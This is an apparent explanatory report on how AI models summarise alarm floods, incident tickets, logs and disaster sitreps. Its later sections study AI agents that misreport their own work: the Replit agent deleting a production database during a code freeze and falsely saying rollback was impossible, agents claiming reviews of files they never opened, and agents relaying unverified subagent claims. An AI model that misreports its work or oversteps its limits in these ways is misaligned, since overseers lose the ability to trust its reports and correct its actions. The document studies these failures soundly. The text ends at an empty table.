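Given the same alarms, a language model might write, "Pump A has stopped, reducing cooling flow and raising the reactor temperature." This summary leaves out the oil pressure, merges the two low-flow alarms into "cooling flow," and attributes the temperature rise to the stopped pump. Nothing in it is false, but an operator who reads it will restart pump A and expect the reactor to cool.

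The mistake would be easier to catch in the original list, where "Low flow, line B" has its own row and anyone who knows the plant can ask why stopping pump A should affect line B. The summary doesn't mention line B, so nothing prompts the question. A "cooling fault" alert also hides the line B alarm, but the operator knows that the alert stands for a group and can look up which members are active. A written summary doesn't show how many alarms went into it or which ones the model left out.

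Software that explains alarms is older than language models. One speaker at the 1997 colloquium described an expert system, a program built from hand-written rules, that matched patterns of alarms on a blast furnace to about 800 possible causes. Its users could follow the decision tree to see how it reached a conclusion. Engineers can also test fixed rules before they rely on them. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests checking proposed changes against the alarms of the past month or year, which would show what each rule would have removed. Engineers could run a language model over the same records, but a good result would be weaker evidence of how it would handle the next flood, because the model has no fixed list of what it may leave out.

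A model can also do better than the rules, which cover only the disturbances their designers foresaw. If a capable model had the plant's piping diagrams, it might well point out that pump A doesn't feed line B and that the second low flow needs its own explanation. This would be more useful to the operator than anything the four older methods could produce. But the operator can't easily tell a summary by a model that checked the piping from one by a model that didn't, especially if the second is better written.

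### Tests with operators

Experiments have given surprisingly weak support to the idea that operators perform better with fewer alarms. In the most realistic one, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission study, six two-person crews from a Finnish nuclear power station worked in a full simulator in Norway. The researchers compared three types of display and three levels of alarm reduction. The first level removed nothing, the second removed nuisance alarms, which cut the total by about 50%, and the third also removed redundant alarms, which brought the cut to about 75%. Each crew handled 16 scenarios, half simple and half complex, for a total of 96 trials.

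Every crew detected every disturbance and dealt with it effectively, however many alarms the software removed. Removing alarms had only modest effects on task performance, workload and situation awareness, and those effects mostly depended on how complex the scenario was. Even so, ten of the 12 operators ranked the largest reduction first, and all 12 ranked no reduction last. The researchers concluded that the crews had adapted by using the many other displays available when the alarm list was unhelpful. When the list filled up, for example, many operators stopped scrolling and switched to displays on which each alarm had a fixed place.

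These operators strongly preferred a change that barely affected their results, which matters for anyone judging an AI summary by whether its users like it. However, six crews are too few to rule out a moderate benefit, and crews that already handle everything well have little room to improve. The study also provides no evidence about the effects of bad groupings. The operators did not identify any important information that the rules had removed, though some worried about this. One wanted the maximum reduction only if the logic was 100% correct.

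Earlier experiments reviewed in the same report had conflicting results for situations like the pump example, where a second fault appears during the first. In the 1985 study by Baker and colleagues, seven crews detected 81% of events that came early in a scenario but only 51% of those that came late, and filtering out about half the alarms made little difference. In Fujita's study in the late 1980s, nine crews of three tested a system that colored alarms by priority. They identified the first fault no faster with it, but noticed the second sooner in three of four scenarios. Fujita's system kept the less important alarms visible while Baker's removed them, but the systems and scenarios differed too much to say why the results did.

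How operators use a display can matter as much as its design. Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* describes a trial from 2007 and 2008 with 45 working operators at Sasol, a South African fuel and chemical company. The operators used a traditional list and two new displays, one organized by equipment and one by time, in six simulated floods lasting eight to ten minutes. Alarms arrived at an average of 110 per ten minutes, but only about 30 were distinct. Merging exact repeats would have shortened the list by almost three quarters without hiding any distinct alarm, though 30 in ten minutes is still a flood.

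During two hours of training, the operators learned to pick one area of the plant, look at the pattern of alarms there, and only then acknowledge them. Those who did this understood the floods better, and the benefit was larger with the time-based display than with the list. Many went back to their old habits. Some believed they were doing better without the method, because they were aware of fewer alarms and didn't realize how many they had missed. A summary that leaves out most of a flood could give its reader the same false confidence. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the article includes no scores and was written partly by staff of Sasol and Honeywell, and the new display runs on Honeywell's control system.

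*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent experiment at a simulated formaldehyde plant. The researchers divided 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups, each with one more aid than the last. The first group had plain white alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarms colored yellow, orange or red by priority, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth also had AI support. All participants faced two simpler faults, then a cooling failure that set off an alarm flood.

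*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among 87 of the participants, colors made no difference to errors in the two simpler scenarios. An error meant letting the reactor reach its most serious temperature alarm. In the flood, the group with colors made fewer errors than the group without (p = 0.034) and kept the reactor under control for longer. If colors had no effect, a gap in errors this large would turn up by chance about 3% of the time. But the researchers made about 30 comparisons between these two groups, so one or two such gaps would be likely even if the colors did nothing. The result does agree with Fujita's, in that sorting the alarms seemed to help in both cases when there were many of them, and the operators could still see the ones at the bottom.

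### AI support and log summaries

The fourth group's AI combined a diagram of causes and probabilities with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. It was not a language model. It detected faults early, warned of the consequences and gave a short list of steps suited to the situation. In the two simpler scenarios, the fourth group reacted and recovered faster than the third and performed better overall.

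During the alarm flood, the AI made no significant difference to errors (p = 0.176), and the only clear change was that people acknowledged more alarms. The experiment had two groups of 21 people, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Participants also faced the flood last, when they may have been tired. Even so, the clear benefits disappeared in the scenario where operators had the most to read, which is discouraging. Amazu and colleagues warn against relying too much on such systems in complex situations.

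Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested the same kind of AI with 47 people at a simulated formaldehyde plant. They found that people performed better and had a lower workload with the AI, but also showed signs of possible over-reliance. They are inconsistent about situation awareness, reporting an increase in the abstract but warning of a possible decrease in the introduction.

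*From Logs to Lessons* (2026) describes a study at Volvo Cars that did use a language model. Ekström, Rhedin Stam and colleagues asked eight software testers to find the causes of five real test failures. For each failure, one tester had the log and a summary by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and another had only the log. Two testers took part twice, once with a summary and once without, which made ten sessions. The logs ran from about 8 to 727 megabytes, so the software cut them into chunks, had the model summarize each chunk, and then had it merge the summaries.

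In the merging step, the model was prompted to build the "backbone" of the summary from points shared by several chunks, and then to add unique information that might be important. A warning that appears only once, like a single low-flow alarm among hundreds, would therefore be outside the backbone and could be added only in the second step.

The researchers measured mental load with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that combines ratings of demands, effort, performance and frustration. Higher scores mean a heavier load, except on performance, where testers rated how well they thought they had done.

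| Median score | With summary | Without summary |
|---|---|---|
| Overall load | 63 | 58.5 |
| Mental demand | 80 | 70 |
| Time pressure | 40 | 30 |
| Effort | 65 | 30 |
| Frustration | 20 | 30 |
| Own performance | 70 | 70 |

Median frustration was lower with the summaries, but the upper range of frustration scores was worse and the overall load was slightly higher. With five sessions on each side, one or two people could have produced any of these differences, and Ekström and colleagues claim no statistical significance. Testers probably needed the extra effort because they had to read the summary and then search the log anyway. Most looked at the summary only near the start, and some had to be reminded that they had one.

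One tester complained that the tool treated "everything that it sees" as "more or less equal to everything else." The tester recognized some of the highlighted errors as normal behavior, but thought someone without the same experience might be misled. This was partly because the model had little information about Volvo's software, and a current model with access to the company's documents would probably do better. The study also dealt with failed tests, with an hour for each and no damage spreading in the meantime, so its conditions differed from those in a control room.

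The researchers made the first summaries from unfiltered logs, but testers could filter a log and request a new summary. Everyone who did so found the new summary more useful. By then they had some idea of what to look for and time to wait for a second version, but an operator in an alarm flood may have neither.

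## Missing details, false statements and missing sources in machine drafts

The testers at Volvo could search the log when a summary didn't help them, but a manager who reads "The 13:50 deployment caused checkout errors" usually has only that sentence. In the invented checkout incident, that draft left out the database lag, presented an engineer's guess as fact and gave no source. Researchers have counted faults like these in other machine-written reports, and their counts vary widely depending on what the model was given to read and how thoroughly someone checked its text.

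### Google's comparison of human and machine summaries

For *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) worked with 18 Google security analysts, 12 of whom had at least ten years' experience. The researchers chose 50 closed incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten each of cloud break-ins, unauthorized cryptocurrency mining, exposed passwords or keys, malware and phishing. An analyst had written a summary of each incident at the time. The researchers gave the rest of each ticket (the running record of an investigation) to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model, which wrote a second summary.

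In the first experiment, 15 analysts read the tickets, compared the two summaries of each incident, labeled A and B in random order, and explained which was better and why. Over 211 comparisons, they preferred the human summary 128 times (61%) and the machine summary 83 times (39%). The researchers then sorted the explanations by topic. The percentages below are shares of all 211 comparisons, and one explanation could cover several topics.

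| Topic | Machine summary worse | Machine summary better |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant details | 35% | 41% |
| Factual accuracy | 42% | 4% |
| Length | 17% | 11% |
| Readability | 2% | 14% |

Analysts complained of missing details in the machine summary in 35% of comparisons, but slightly more often they praised it for including useful details. In many of the cases where they praised it, the human summary had left out those details, such as how the attacker got in. The two summaries differed most in accuracy. Analysts noted false or imprecise statements in the machine summary in 42% of comparisons, and in the human summary in 4%.

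Some of the false statements were minor, such as giving an incident's internal codename as the name of the malware. Others could have badly misled a responder. One summary implied that security tools had blocked malware before it ran, although its first stage had run. Another made a break-in seem more severe than it was by implying that the affected machine was running a machine-learning model. Several summaries included invented remediation. One stated that the "project owner is working to improve security measures," which the ticket did not mention. Another falsely stated that the team was working with a manufacturer.

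Invented repair work would do the most harm during an incident, because a manager who believes that someone is already fixing the problem has no reason to assign anyone to it. A missing detail can instead make an incident look worse than it is. One machine summary of an exposed key left out that investigators had found no evidence of anyone using it, so its reader might have prepared for a much more serious incident.

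Analysts were almost evenly split between the human and machine summaries for phishing and cryptocurrency mining, but for malware they preferred the human summary in 33 of 42 comparisons and complained of missing details in 26. The prompt was probably part of the reason. It asked for two or three sentences that a junior colleague could understand, without technical words, code or dates, but a malware report depends on technical details such as file names. The analysts may have been marking the model down for following its instructions. Leaving out dates does little harm in a summary of a closed case but would be a serious fault in a live status report.

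The share of machine summaries that contained an error can't be inferred from the 42% figure. Analysts saw each of the 50 summaries about four times and only had to justify a preference, so they could easily have passed over a mistake that didn't affect their choice. When analysts later edited drafts by the same model, they reported correcting at least one fact in 59% of cases. An editor responsible for the final text has more reason to check every statement.

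### What happened when analysts edited the drafts

In the second experiment, 15 analysts each wrote finished summaries of up to ten incidents, half from scratch and half from the machine's draft. They changed a median of 27% of the draft, measured in characters. About one draft in four needed almost no changes, but some were so poor that the analyst deleted them and started again.

The analysts took 250 seconds on average to edit a draft and 310 seconds to write from scratch, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.208). In both conditions they had to read up on an unfamiliar incident, which may have taken most of the time. They found editing easier than writing from scratch for 48% of the drafts and harder for 17%.

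Kramer and colleagues then asked two other analysts to compare the 75 edited drafts with the original human summaries. In 150 comparisons, the analysts preferred the edited draft 116 times (77%) and the original 17 times (11%), and rated the two about equal in the other 17.

This is the study's most encouraging result, but the model may not be the only reason for it. Analysts had written the originals during their daily work, perhaps in a hurry. The people who edited the drafts had a list of what makes a good summary and knew they were in a study. In the same experiment, analysts also wrote 67 summaries from scratch under the same conditions, but the final comparison didn't include them. Including them would have separated the effect of the draft from the effect of a second, more careful attempt. The edited drafts were also longer than the originals, with a median of 345 characters against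 264, and the raters may have liked the extra detail.

The people who did the editing were less enthusiastic. Of the 13 who answered a survey, five thought they produced better summaries with AI, five thought they did better from scratch, and three saw no difference. Those who disliked the drafts mostly objected to having to check them for false statements. One analyst valued writing summaries because it "forces me to zoom out of the details" and confirm that the investigation had answered its original questions, which someone who only corrects a finished draft may never do.

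The study used completed investigations rather than live incidents, so the model had a full record and nobody had to act on the summaries. During an incident, the record would be shorter and more contradictory, and the editor would have less time. Gemini 1.5 Flash is also more than two years old, so the percentages are out of date. The examples are still useful as a list of things to look for in a draft.

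### What newer models leave out

A more recent test is harder because the model has no investigator's notes to summarize. *SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) starts from 90 public reports on real software incidents. For each report, a language model generated an artificial log, averaging 56,000 entries, and a detailed reference summary. The model under test receives only the log and has to infer what happened. Two other models compare its summary with the reference and grade the match from 0 to 1. The researchers, who work for the monitoring company Dynatrace, treat 0.75, a "good match," as the threshold for a reliable account.

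The best of the 14 models, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.73. The top models scored near the maximum on the overall diagnosis, but mostly between 0.7 and 0.8 on the sequence of events and the supporting evidence. In the GPT-5.4 summaries with the weakest support, Iakovlev and colleagues found that the model had mainly omitted or misread critical evidence.

A draft with the right diagnosis can still cause damage if it gets a detail wrong. Suppose a database began corrupting orders at 13:40, and the draft correctly names the database as the cause but gives the start time as 13:50. An engineer who trusts that time and restores the 13:45 backup will bring back five minutes of corrupted orders. The correct diagnosis may make the engineer less likely to question the time.

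GPT-5.4 took about seven minutes per summary at its medium setting and cost $1.56. The invented checkout incident lasted 18 minutes, so a draft that took seven could be out of date by the time it was finished. OpenAI released the model in March 2026 and has since released stronger ones, which would probably score higher. But the artificial logs are tidier than real ones because they cover only the part of a system relevant to the incident. The judges also grade without seeing the logs, so their grades can't be more reliable than the reference summaries.

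Missing details are especially hard to count because someone first has to notice that they are missing. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a tool that looks for them in machine-written summaries of hospital stays. The tool listed ten suspected omissions for each of 25 summaries, and two clinicians independently reviewed all 250. At least one clinician considered 141 of the omissions (56%) meaningful, and both considered 71 (28%) meaningful. In 24 of the 25 summaries, the tool found at least one omission that both clinicians considered meaningful.

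A rival method that used a language model as the judge found such an omission in only 12 of the same 25 summaries. A hospital that relied on it might have concluded that about half of its summaries were complete. The clinicians disagreed on half of the omissions that at least one of them had accepted, so there was no single correct list of what a summary should contain. A status report with several kinds of reader would have the same problem.

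### Situation reports with every heading and few official figures

Models can also write a report that looks complete because it covers all the expected topics. Kumar compared 121 professional sitreps with 261 reports that two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote from tweets. The reports covered five disasters: Cyclone Idai, Hurricanes Irma and Maria, an earthquake in Puebla, Mexico, and floods in Kerala, India. Half of the prompts named the topics to cover.

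To decide what a sitrep should contain, Kumar had a model label the information in 56 professional reports on Idai. Kumar then reviewed the most common labels and approved a list of 15 kinds of information, including casualties, damage, access, funding, shelter and the report's own date and issuer. For each report, a judge model scored each kind as absent (0), partial (0.5) or present (1). The completeness of a report *d* is the average of these scores:

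*C*(*d*) = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₘ) / *m*

Here *m* is the number of kinds for which the judge gave a usable answer, normally 15. A report that fully covers ten kinds, partly covers four and omits one scores (10 + 4 × 0.5) / 15 = 0.80. The formula measures whether a report covers a topic, not whether the content is correct. If a flood has killed 600 people, a report that puts the death toll at 12 gets the same credit for casualties as one with the right number.

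On Idai, the best group of machine reports averaged 0.827 and the professional reports 0.821. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.852), and three other judge models scored the professional reports higher. The comparison may also have favored the machines, because the judge models received only the first 20,000 characters of each report, and more than half of the professional reports on the three main disasters were longer than that. When Kumar had 12 of the long reports judged in full, their scores rose by an average of 0.056, about nine times the gap between the two groups.

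The results for figures were very different. The table shows how many figures in official reports also appeared in machine reports from the same day. Casualty figures cover people dead, injured or missing.

| Disaster | All official figures | Casualty figures |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclone Idai | 11.0% | 33.0% |
| Hurricane Irma | 5.4% | 52.1% |
| Hurricane Maria | 8.9% | 12.5% |

The main reason was that most of the official figures never appeared in that day's tweets. Kumar checked 50 figures that the software had marked as absent from the tweets and confirmed that 45 were absent. The models mostly copied the figures they did have correctly. Between 85% and 90% of the figures in their reports matched a number in the tweets, and in 24 of the 25 matches checked by hand, both numbers referred to the same thing.

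These drafts therefore had a different weakness from Google's. The models invented few numbers, but most of the numbers they repeated were not the ones aid agencies were using. An official who checked such a draft against its sources would find few errors but still not know how many people needed shelter.

The machine reports also scored lower than professional reports on stating their date, issuing organization, report number and authority. The gap was 0.20 to 0.46 on a 0-to-1 scale and appeared for every disaster and with every judge. Tweets have no report number or issuing office for a model to copy. Publishing software could add the date automatically, but the authority has to come from an office willing to put its name to the report.

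Kumar's results have several limits. Kumar was the only person who checked the judges' scores, on 100 items from a single disaster, and had also approved the topic list. The list has no entry for marking a figure as unconfirmed, so a report that did this well would get no credit for it. The number-matching software missed some figures that were in the tweets and counted many coincidences as matches. Kumar did not test the reports with practitioners, so the study cannot show whether a relief worker would notice the missing figures or make a worse decision without them.

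The humanitarian pipeline that Decostanzi and colleagues built avoids part of the problem by drawing on official documents and news articles and citing them. They measured citation recall, which is how often the cited passages together support the whole statement, and citation precision, which is how often each individual citation supports the statement it accompanies. Both were above 76%, so a reader who relied on the citations would still find a weak one fairly often. Neither measure counts missing details, so a report consisting of one well-cited sentence would score 100% on both.

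### Scores that reward a wrong draft

Developers often grade a draft by how closely it resembles a human-written one, because software can do this in seconds. A common score, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the correct report is "A slow database caused the checkout errors." The wrong sentence "A faulty deployment caused the checkout errors" shares a sequence of five of its seven words and scores 5/7, or 0.71. The correct sentence "Customers couldn't pay because the database lagged" also has seven words, but its longest shared sequence is one word, so it scores 1/7, or 0.14.

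BERTScore is supposed to recognize paraphrases by comparing embeddings instead of exact words, but it tracked completeness no better than ROUGE-L in Kumar's tests. ROUGE-L had no significant relationship with completeness on Idai, Irma or Maria, while BERTScore tended to fall as completeness rose (correlations between −0.43 and −0.47). This was partly because the more complete reports were longer and so had more text that differed from the human version. Kumar also asked a model to rate the reports for usefulness, clarity, organization and credibility. As completeness rose, the ratings rose on Idai and fell on the two hurricanes, but none of these relationships was statistically reliable. Even so, a 2026 competition for machine-written sitreps ranked its entries partly by BERTScore.

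*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a wrong answer with a high score. In July 2022, Google customers could not attach files to their support requests for five and a half hours. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. A model instead blamed "the backend service, API, or database handling file uploads." Its answer scored well because it shared common terms, such as "file upload" and "users," with the correct one.

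The researchers point out that explanations of outages often have the form "A failed because of B." The model can copy A from the description it was given, guess at B, and still get most of the credit on a similarity score, even though B is the only part useful to the engineer who has to fix the outage.

### How often AI names the right cause

Tran and colleagues measured how often models correctly identified the cause of an incident. They collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, removed anything that revealed the cause, and gave models a short description of the kind available early in an incident. They then checked by hand 375 answers from GPT-4.1 and two other models from 2025. Only 26.4% of these answers named the right cause, and most of the correct ones were vague.

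A model cited lack of evidence instead of naming a cause in only 16 of the 375 cases. This is more worrying than the low accuracy. No one could identify a load balancer as the cause from a few sentences about failing file uploads, so "unknown" would often have been the best answer.

Models do much better when they can look at the failing system's data. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, tested them on 90 failures from eight public datasets, most of them caused deliberately. The models had to name the faulty component using measurements and, in most cases, logs or records of calls between services. With simple tools for searching this data, or with a package of it in one prompt, three mid-range models got their first answer right in 65% to 77% of cases on average. Two stronger models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, reached between 74% and 89%. The best statistical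 method without a language model scored 39%, and random guessing would have scored about 5%.

Five older AI systems with procedures designed by experts scored only 16% to 53% with the same mid-range models. In one case, a shopping-cart service was returning errors because it could not reach the inventory service. The inventory service produced no errors because requests had stopped arriving. One expert-designed system followed a procedure that had no step for reading logs, and identified the cart service as the cause. A model that was free to search found more than a thousand "connection refused" entries in the logs and identified the inventory service instead. An alert summary could easily make the same mistake, because the part that raises the most alerts is often not the part that has failed.

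A model can also give different answers when asked the same question more than once. Bi and colleagues ran some of the tests three times. When GPT-6 Luna, a mid-range model, used search tools, it was right in some runs and wrong in others for about a third of the failures. For GPT-6.1 Sol, this happened in 7% to 8% of them. Two engineers who separately ask Luna about the same outage could therefore post conflicting causes in the incident channel, each with a plausible explanation.

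The researchers made the cases simpler than most real outages by excluding failures with several causes and failures that left no visible evidence, and by giving every model the time period of the incident. They could not afford to test Anthropic's Fable and Opus models or Google's Argon.

Models score lower on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026), a stricter test developed with IBM that covers 59 incidents in Kubernetes systems. A model that misses any true cause scores zero for that attempt. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its answers that are correct, so in an incident with one true cause, naming that cause and a false one earns 0.5. At the launch in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best average, 47%. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led the leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* with 56.2%.

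Longer investigations did not produce better answers. At the launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took an average of 83 steps per incident and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 steps and scored 46%. According to Artificial Analysis, models that investigated for too long tended to add symptoms to their lists of causes. In a status report, each extra cause could send another team to check a working part of the system.

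| Test | What the model has to work with | What earns a full score | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | A short early description | The right cause, even if vague | 27% (GPT-4.1) |
| Bi and colleagues | Measurements, often logs and call records | The faulty component as the first answer | 89% (GPT-6.1 Sol) |
| Artificial Analysis | Alerts, logs, measurements and a map of the system | Every true cause and no false ones | 56% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

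The tests used different models, incidents and rules, so the table cannot show how much any of these mattered. But it suggests that a manager should check what a model had access to before trusting the cause given in its draft. A tool that reads only the incident channel is closer to the first row, even if it runs on one of the strongest models.

In all three tests, the incident was over and the data no longer changed. Palcuie (2026), in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, draws on experience with live incidents as a reliability engineer at Anthropic. Palcuie writes that AI is superhuman at reading logs but still has trouble telling causes from coincidences. That would make the checkout incident a hard case. Errors fell after the rollback began, but they would also have fallen if the database had happened to recover at 14:10. The engineers would need the database's own measurements to tell which had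 happened.

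## When an AI agent reports on its own work or relies on another system's report

In the hypothetical checkout incident, engineers did the work and a model described it. An AI agent, which is a language model with tools for running commands, changing files or restarting services, can do both. It could start the rollback at 14:09 and then report, "Rollback complete, checkout is healthy."

When an engineer does the rollback, a manager who doubts the AI's draft can read the engineer's messages or ask the engineer for details. When an AI agent both does the rollback and reports on it, its report may be the only description of the work that anyone sees. The manager can ask the agent whether it is sure, but the answer comes from the same source. The agent also chose which checks to run, so even a careful reader of its evidence can miss problems it didn't check for.

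The agent's report could be wrong for several reasons, each of which leaves different traces.

| Kind of error | What the agent did (invented example) | What the system logs contain |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Ran a health check and overlooked that it covered only US servers | A real check that doesn't support "healthy" |
| Unchecked assumption | Finished the rollback and took it for granted that checkout worked | A rollback with no check after it |
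| False account | Reported a successful test payment that it never made | No test payment |

A "false account" here is a report that doesn't match what the agent did, whether or not the agent intended to deceive anyone. Intent is much harder to establish, and it makes little difference to a manager deciding whether to send the engineers home.

### The Replit case

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software. On July 18, he posted on X that the agent had deleted the company's entire database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software.

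Lemkin then asked about recovery. In a post that LatestLY reproduced, he wrote that the agent had called a database rollback impossible because it had destroyed every version, but "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually and that he suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

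Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on July 20 that the agent had deleted production data, the data used by a live service, and called this unacceptable. According to NDTV, he wrote that Replit had backups that users could restore with one click. Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, and Replit began separating development and production databases.

The wrong answer about recovery could have done more harm than the deletion. A responder who believed it might have started rebuilding the data by hand or told customers it was gone. Lemkin had other sources. The description of the rollback feature, as quoted by The Stack, covers "any database changes" but refers to the "development environment," so a worried reader might not have known whether the feature applied to production data. Trying the rollback showed that it did.

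The agent's claim that Replit could not roll back a database may have been an unchecked assumption about the product. Its claim that it had destroyed every version was a false account of its own actions, because at least one version survived. A log of the agent's commands would show whether it had looked for backups before answering.

When Lemkin asked why this had happened, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking," Tom's Hardware reported. The model generated this apparent confession in the same way as its wrong answer about the rollback. Breunig (2026) argues in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything. An incident review that gave panic as the cause would be recording a plausible sentence as if it were a finding.

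### How often agents misreport their work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that agents gave software developers during real work. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim contradicted the agent's own records or went beyond what those records supported. Fifty-seven reports contained three or more such claims.

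They also analyzed 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, for example by reporting that a fix worked when it had only changed the code. Only 13 claims (4%) misstated whether or when an action took place or what it changed. This suggests that unchecked assumptions are much more common than false accounts of what the agent did. But the sample includes only problems that users noticed, and users probably notice a feature that still doesn't work more easily than a check that the agent reported but never ran.

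In one case that closely resembles an incident report, an agent submitted a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy." A health check had passed, but it was for the previous version, which was still running. The new version had not started. During an outage, a manager who read that report might have told everyone to stop looking for the fault.

Sorting out such a claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity, although half of the cases took less than six minutes. These times exclude the time the user spent reading and typing. The developers had volunteered to share their sessions and were working on public projects, so the rates may differ in companies. Nobody has measured them during outages.

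Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, found many more false accounts by comparing agents' reports with the record of what each agent had opened, which users rarely see. They gave 12 models five tasks that required reading a set of files, such as reviewing the configuration of a company's servers or deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. The standard was lenient, because an agent got credit for a whole file if it had seen one line that appeared nowhere else.

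Even so, agents skipped at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). The agent claimed to have reviewed everything in 53% of those incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 28%, and admitted it in 20%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%.

The researchers made the tasks long and demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. The percentages therefore don't apply to short jobs such as restarting a server. They are more relevant to an agent that has to search hundreds of logs for a second fault and then reports that it found none.

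Developers publish their own tests of new models in documents called system cards, and these figures can look much better. Digital Applied (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's June 2026 card, Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, Fable 5 gave a misleading report in 40 of 100 runs. The two tests measured different things, and the gap between their results is a good reason not to quote a single "honesty rate" for a model.

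The June card also covers 886 sessions in which Anthropic's staff used the closely related Mythos 5. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the card, the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, reports that the new model is less likely than earlier models to falsely claim to have completed a task. It is unclear whether models have improved since then. In a tentative November post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes Fable 5.2 misstating numbers in its own code and judges that it overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5.

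Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may be responsible. If the people or programs grading a model see only its final report, a confident claim of success can earn a better grade than an admission that the work is incomplete. They did not test this explanation, but OpenAI has given a similar one for false claims by its earlier model o3.

### When one system reads another's report

A large incident may involve several agents, with one checking the database, another the network, and a third combining their findings into a status report. Like the manager, the third agent learns about the others' work mainly from their reports.

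Yang and colleagues describe an agent that was investigating why an app played no sound. It delegated part of the work and was told that one component might not be receiving audio. In its final report, the agent stated as fact that the component "doesn't carry audio data," which later tests did not establish. The agent had left out the word "might," much as the engineer's question mark was left out of the checkout draft, and the developer who read the report had not seen the original suggestion.

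An error in a written record can affect later work. Another agent added four items to a list of six and reported that there were now 14. The wrong total also went into a file that tracked the project's state. The user noticed the error, but otherwise an agent that resumed the work later could have started from that number with no reason to recount.

Some agents split a task among subagents, which are other copies or models that each do one part. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgment, in its card for Claude Opus 5, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them." They either required or prohibited subagents in 1,200 further runs with six models. Requiring subagents led to more complete reviews, but when a review was still incomplete, the final report did not disclose this in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. A coordinating agent may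 have no information that a subagent skipped a file.

Models can also read reports from ordinary software. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested what happens when such a report is wrong. Models were asked to decide whether short pieces of C and C++ code contained a security flaw. The code came in pairs, with the flaw in one version and the repair in the other. The models also received notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were true, while others falsely stated that a missing safety check was present or that an existing check was missing. A model could detect either kind of false note by reading the code.

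A model called deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. Four of seven models tested later lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms caused no such drop. With them, deepseek-chat correctly cleared 79% of the repaired functions, up from 67% with true notes, because the alarm prompted it to look for the check, which it found.

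Some models call almost everything flawed, which hides how much the notes influence them. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved the verdicts toward its own claim:

*A* = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(flawed | false alarm) − P(flawed | true notes)]

P is the share of functions that get a given verdict. The part about assurances uses the flawed functions, and the part about alarms uses the repaired ones. *A* is zero if a model follows both kinds of false note equally. Across the seven later models, *A* averaged 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24.

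Telling the models to treat assurances as claims that needed checking seemed to work at first, but the benefit disappeared on new code. The researchers got better results by having the model check each note against the code in a separate request, then showing it which notes had failed. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points (p = 0.002) and did no harm when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

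All 11 model configurations came from Chinese developers, most ran with reasoning turned off, and each function appeared without the rest of its program. It is unknown whether a current model would treat monitoring data the same way during an outage. If it did, it would investigate "database lagging" but copy a mistaken "database healthy" into the status report without checking it. An error of omission would then begin when the model accepted another system's output, before anyone read the report.

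### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Every agent in a team can report accurately on its own part while the whole system fails. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, they had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required it to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

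Teams of agents generally built less safe software than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The teams tested the finished system less often and so discovered fewer of its dangerous errors. When they discovered one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's responsibility. After the researchers accounted for differences in testing, discovering and fixing problems, the single agent's advantage shrank by 84%.

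| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team (percentage points) |
|---|---|
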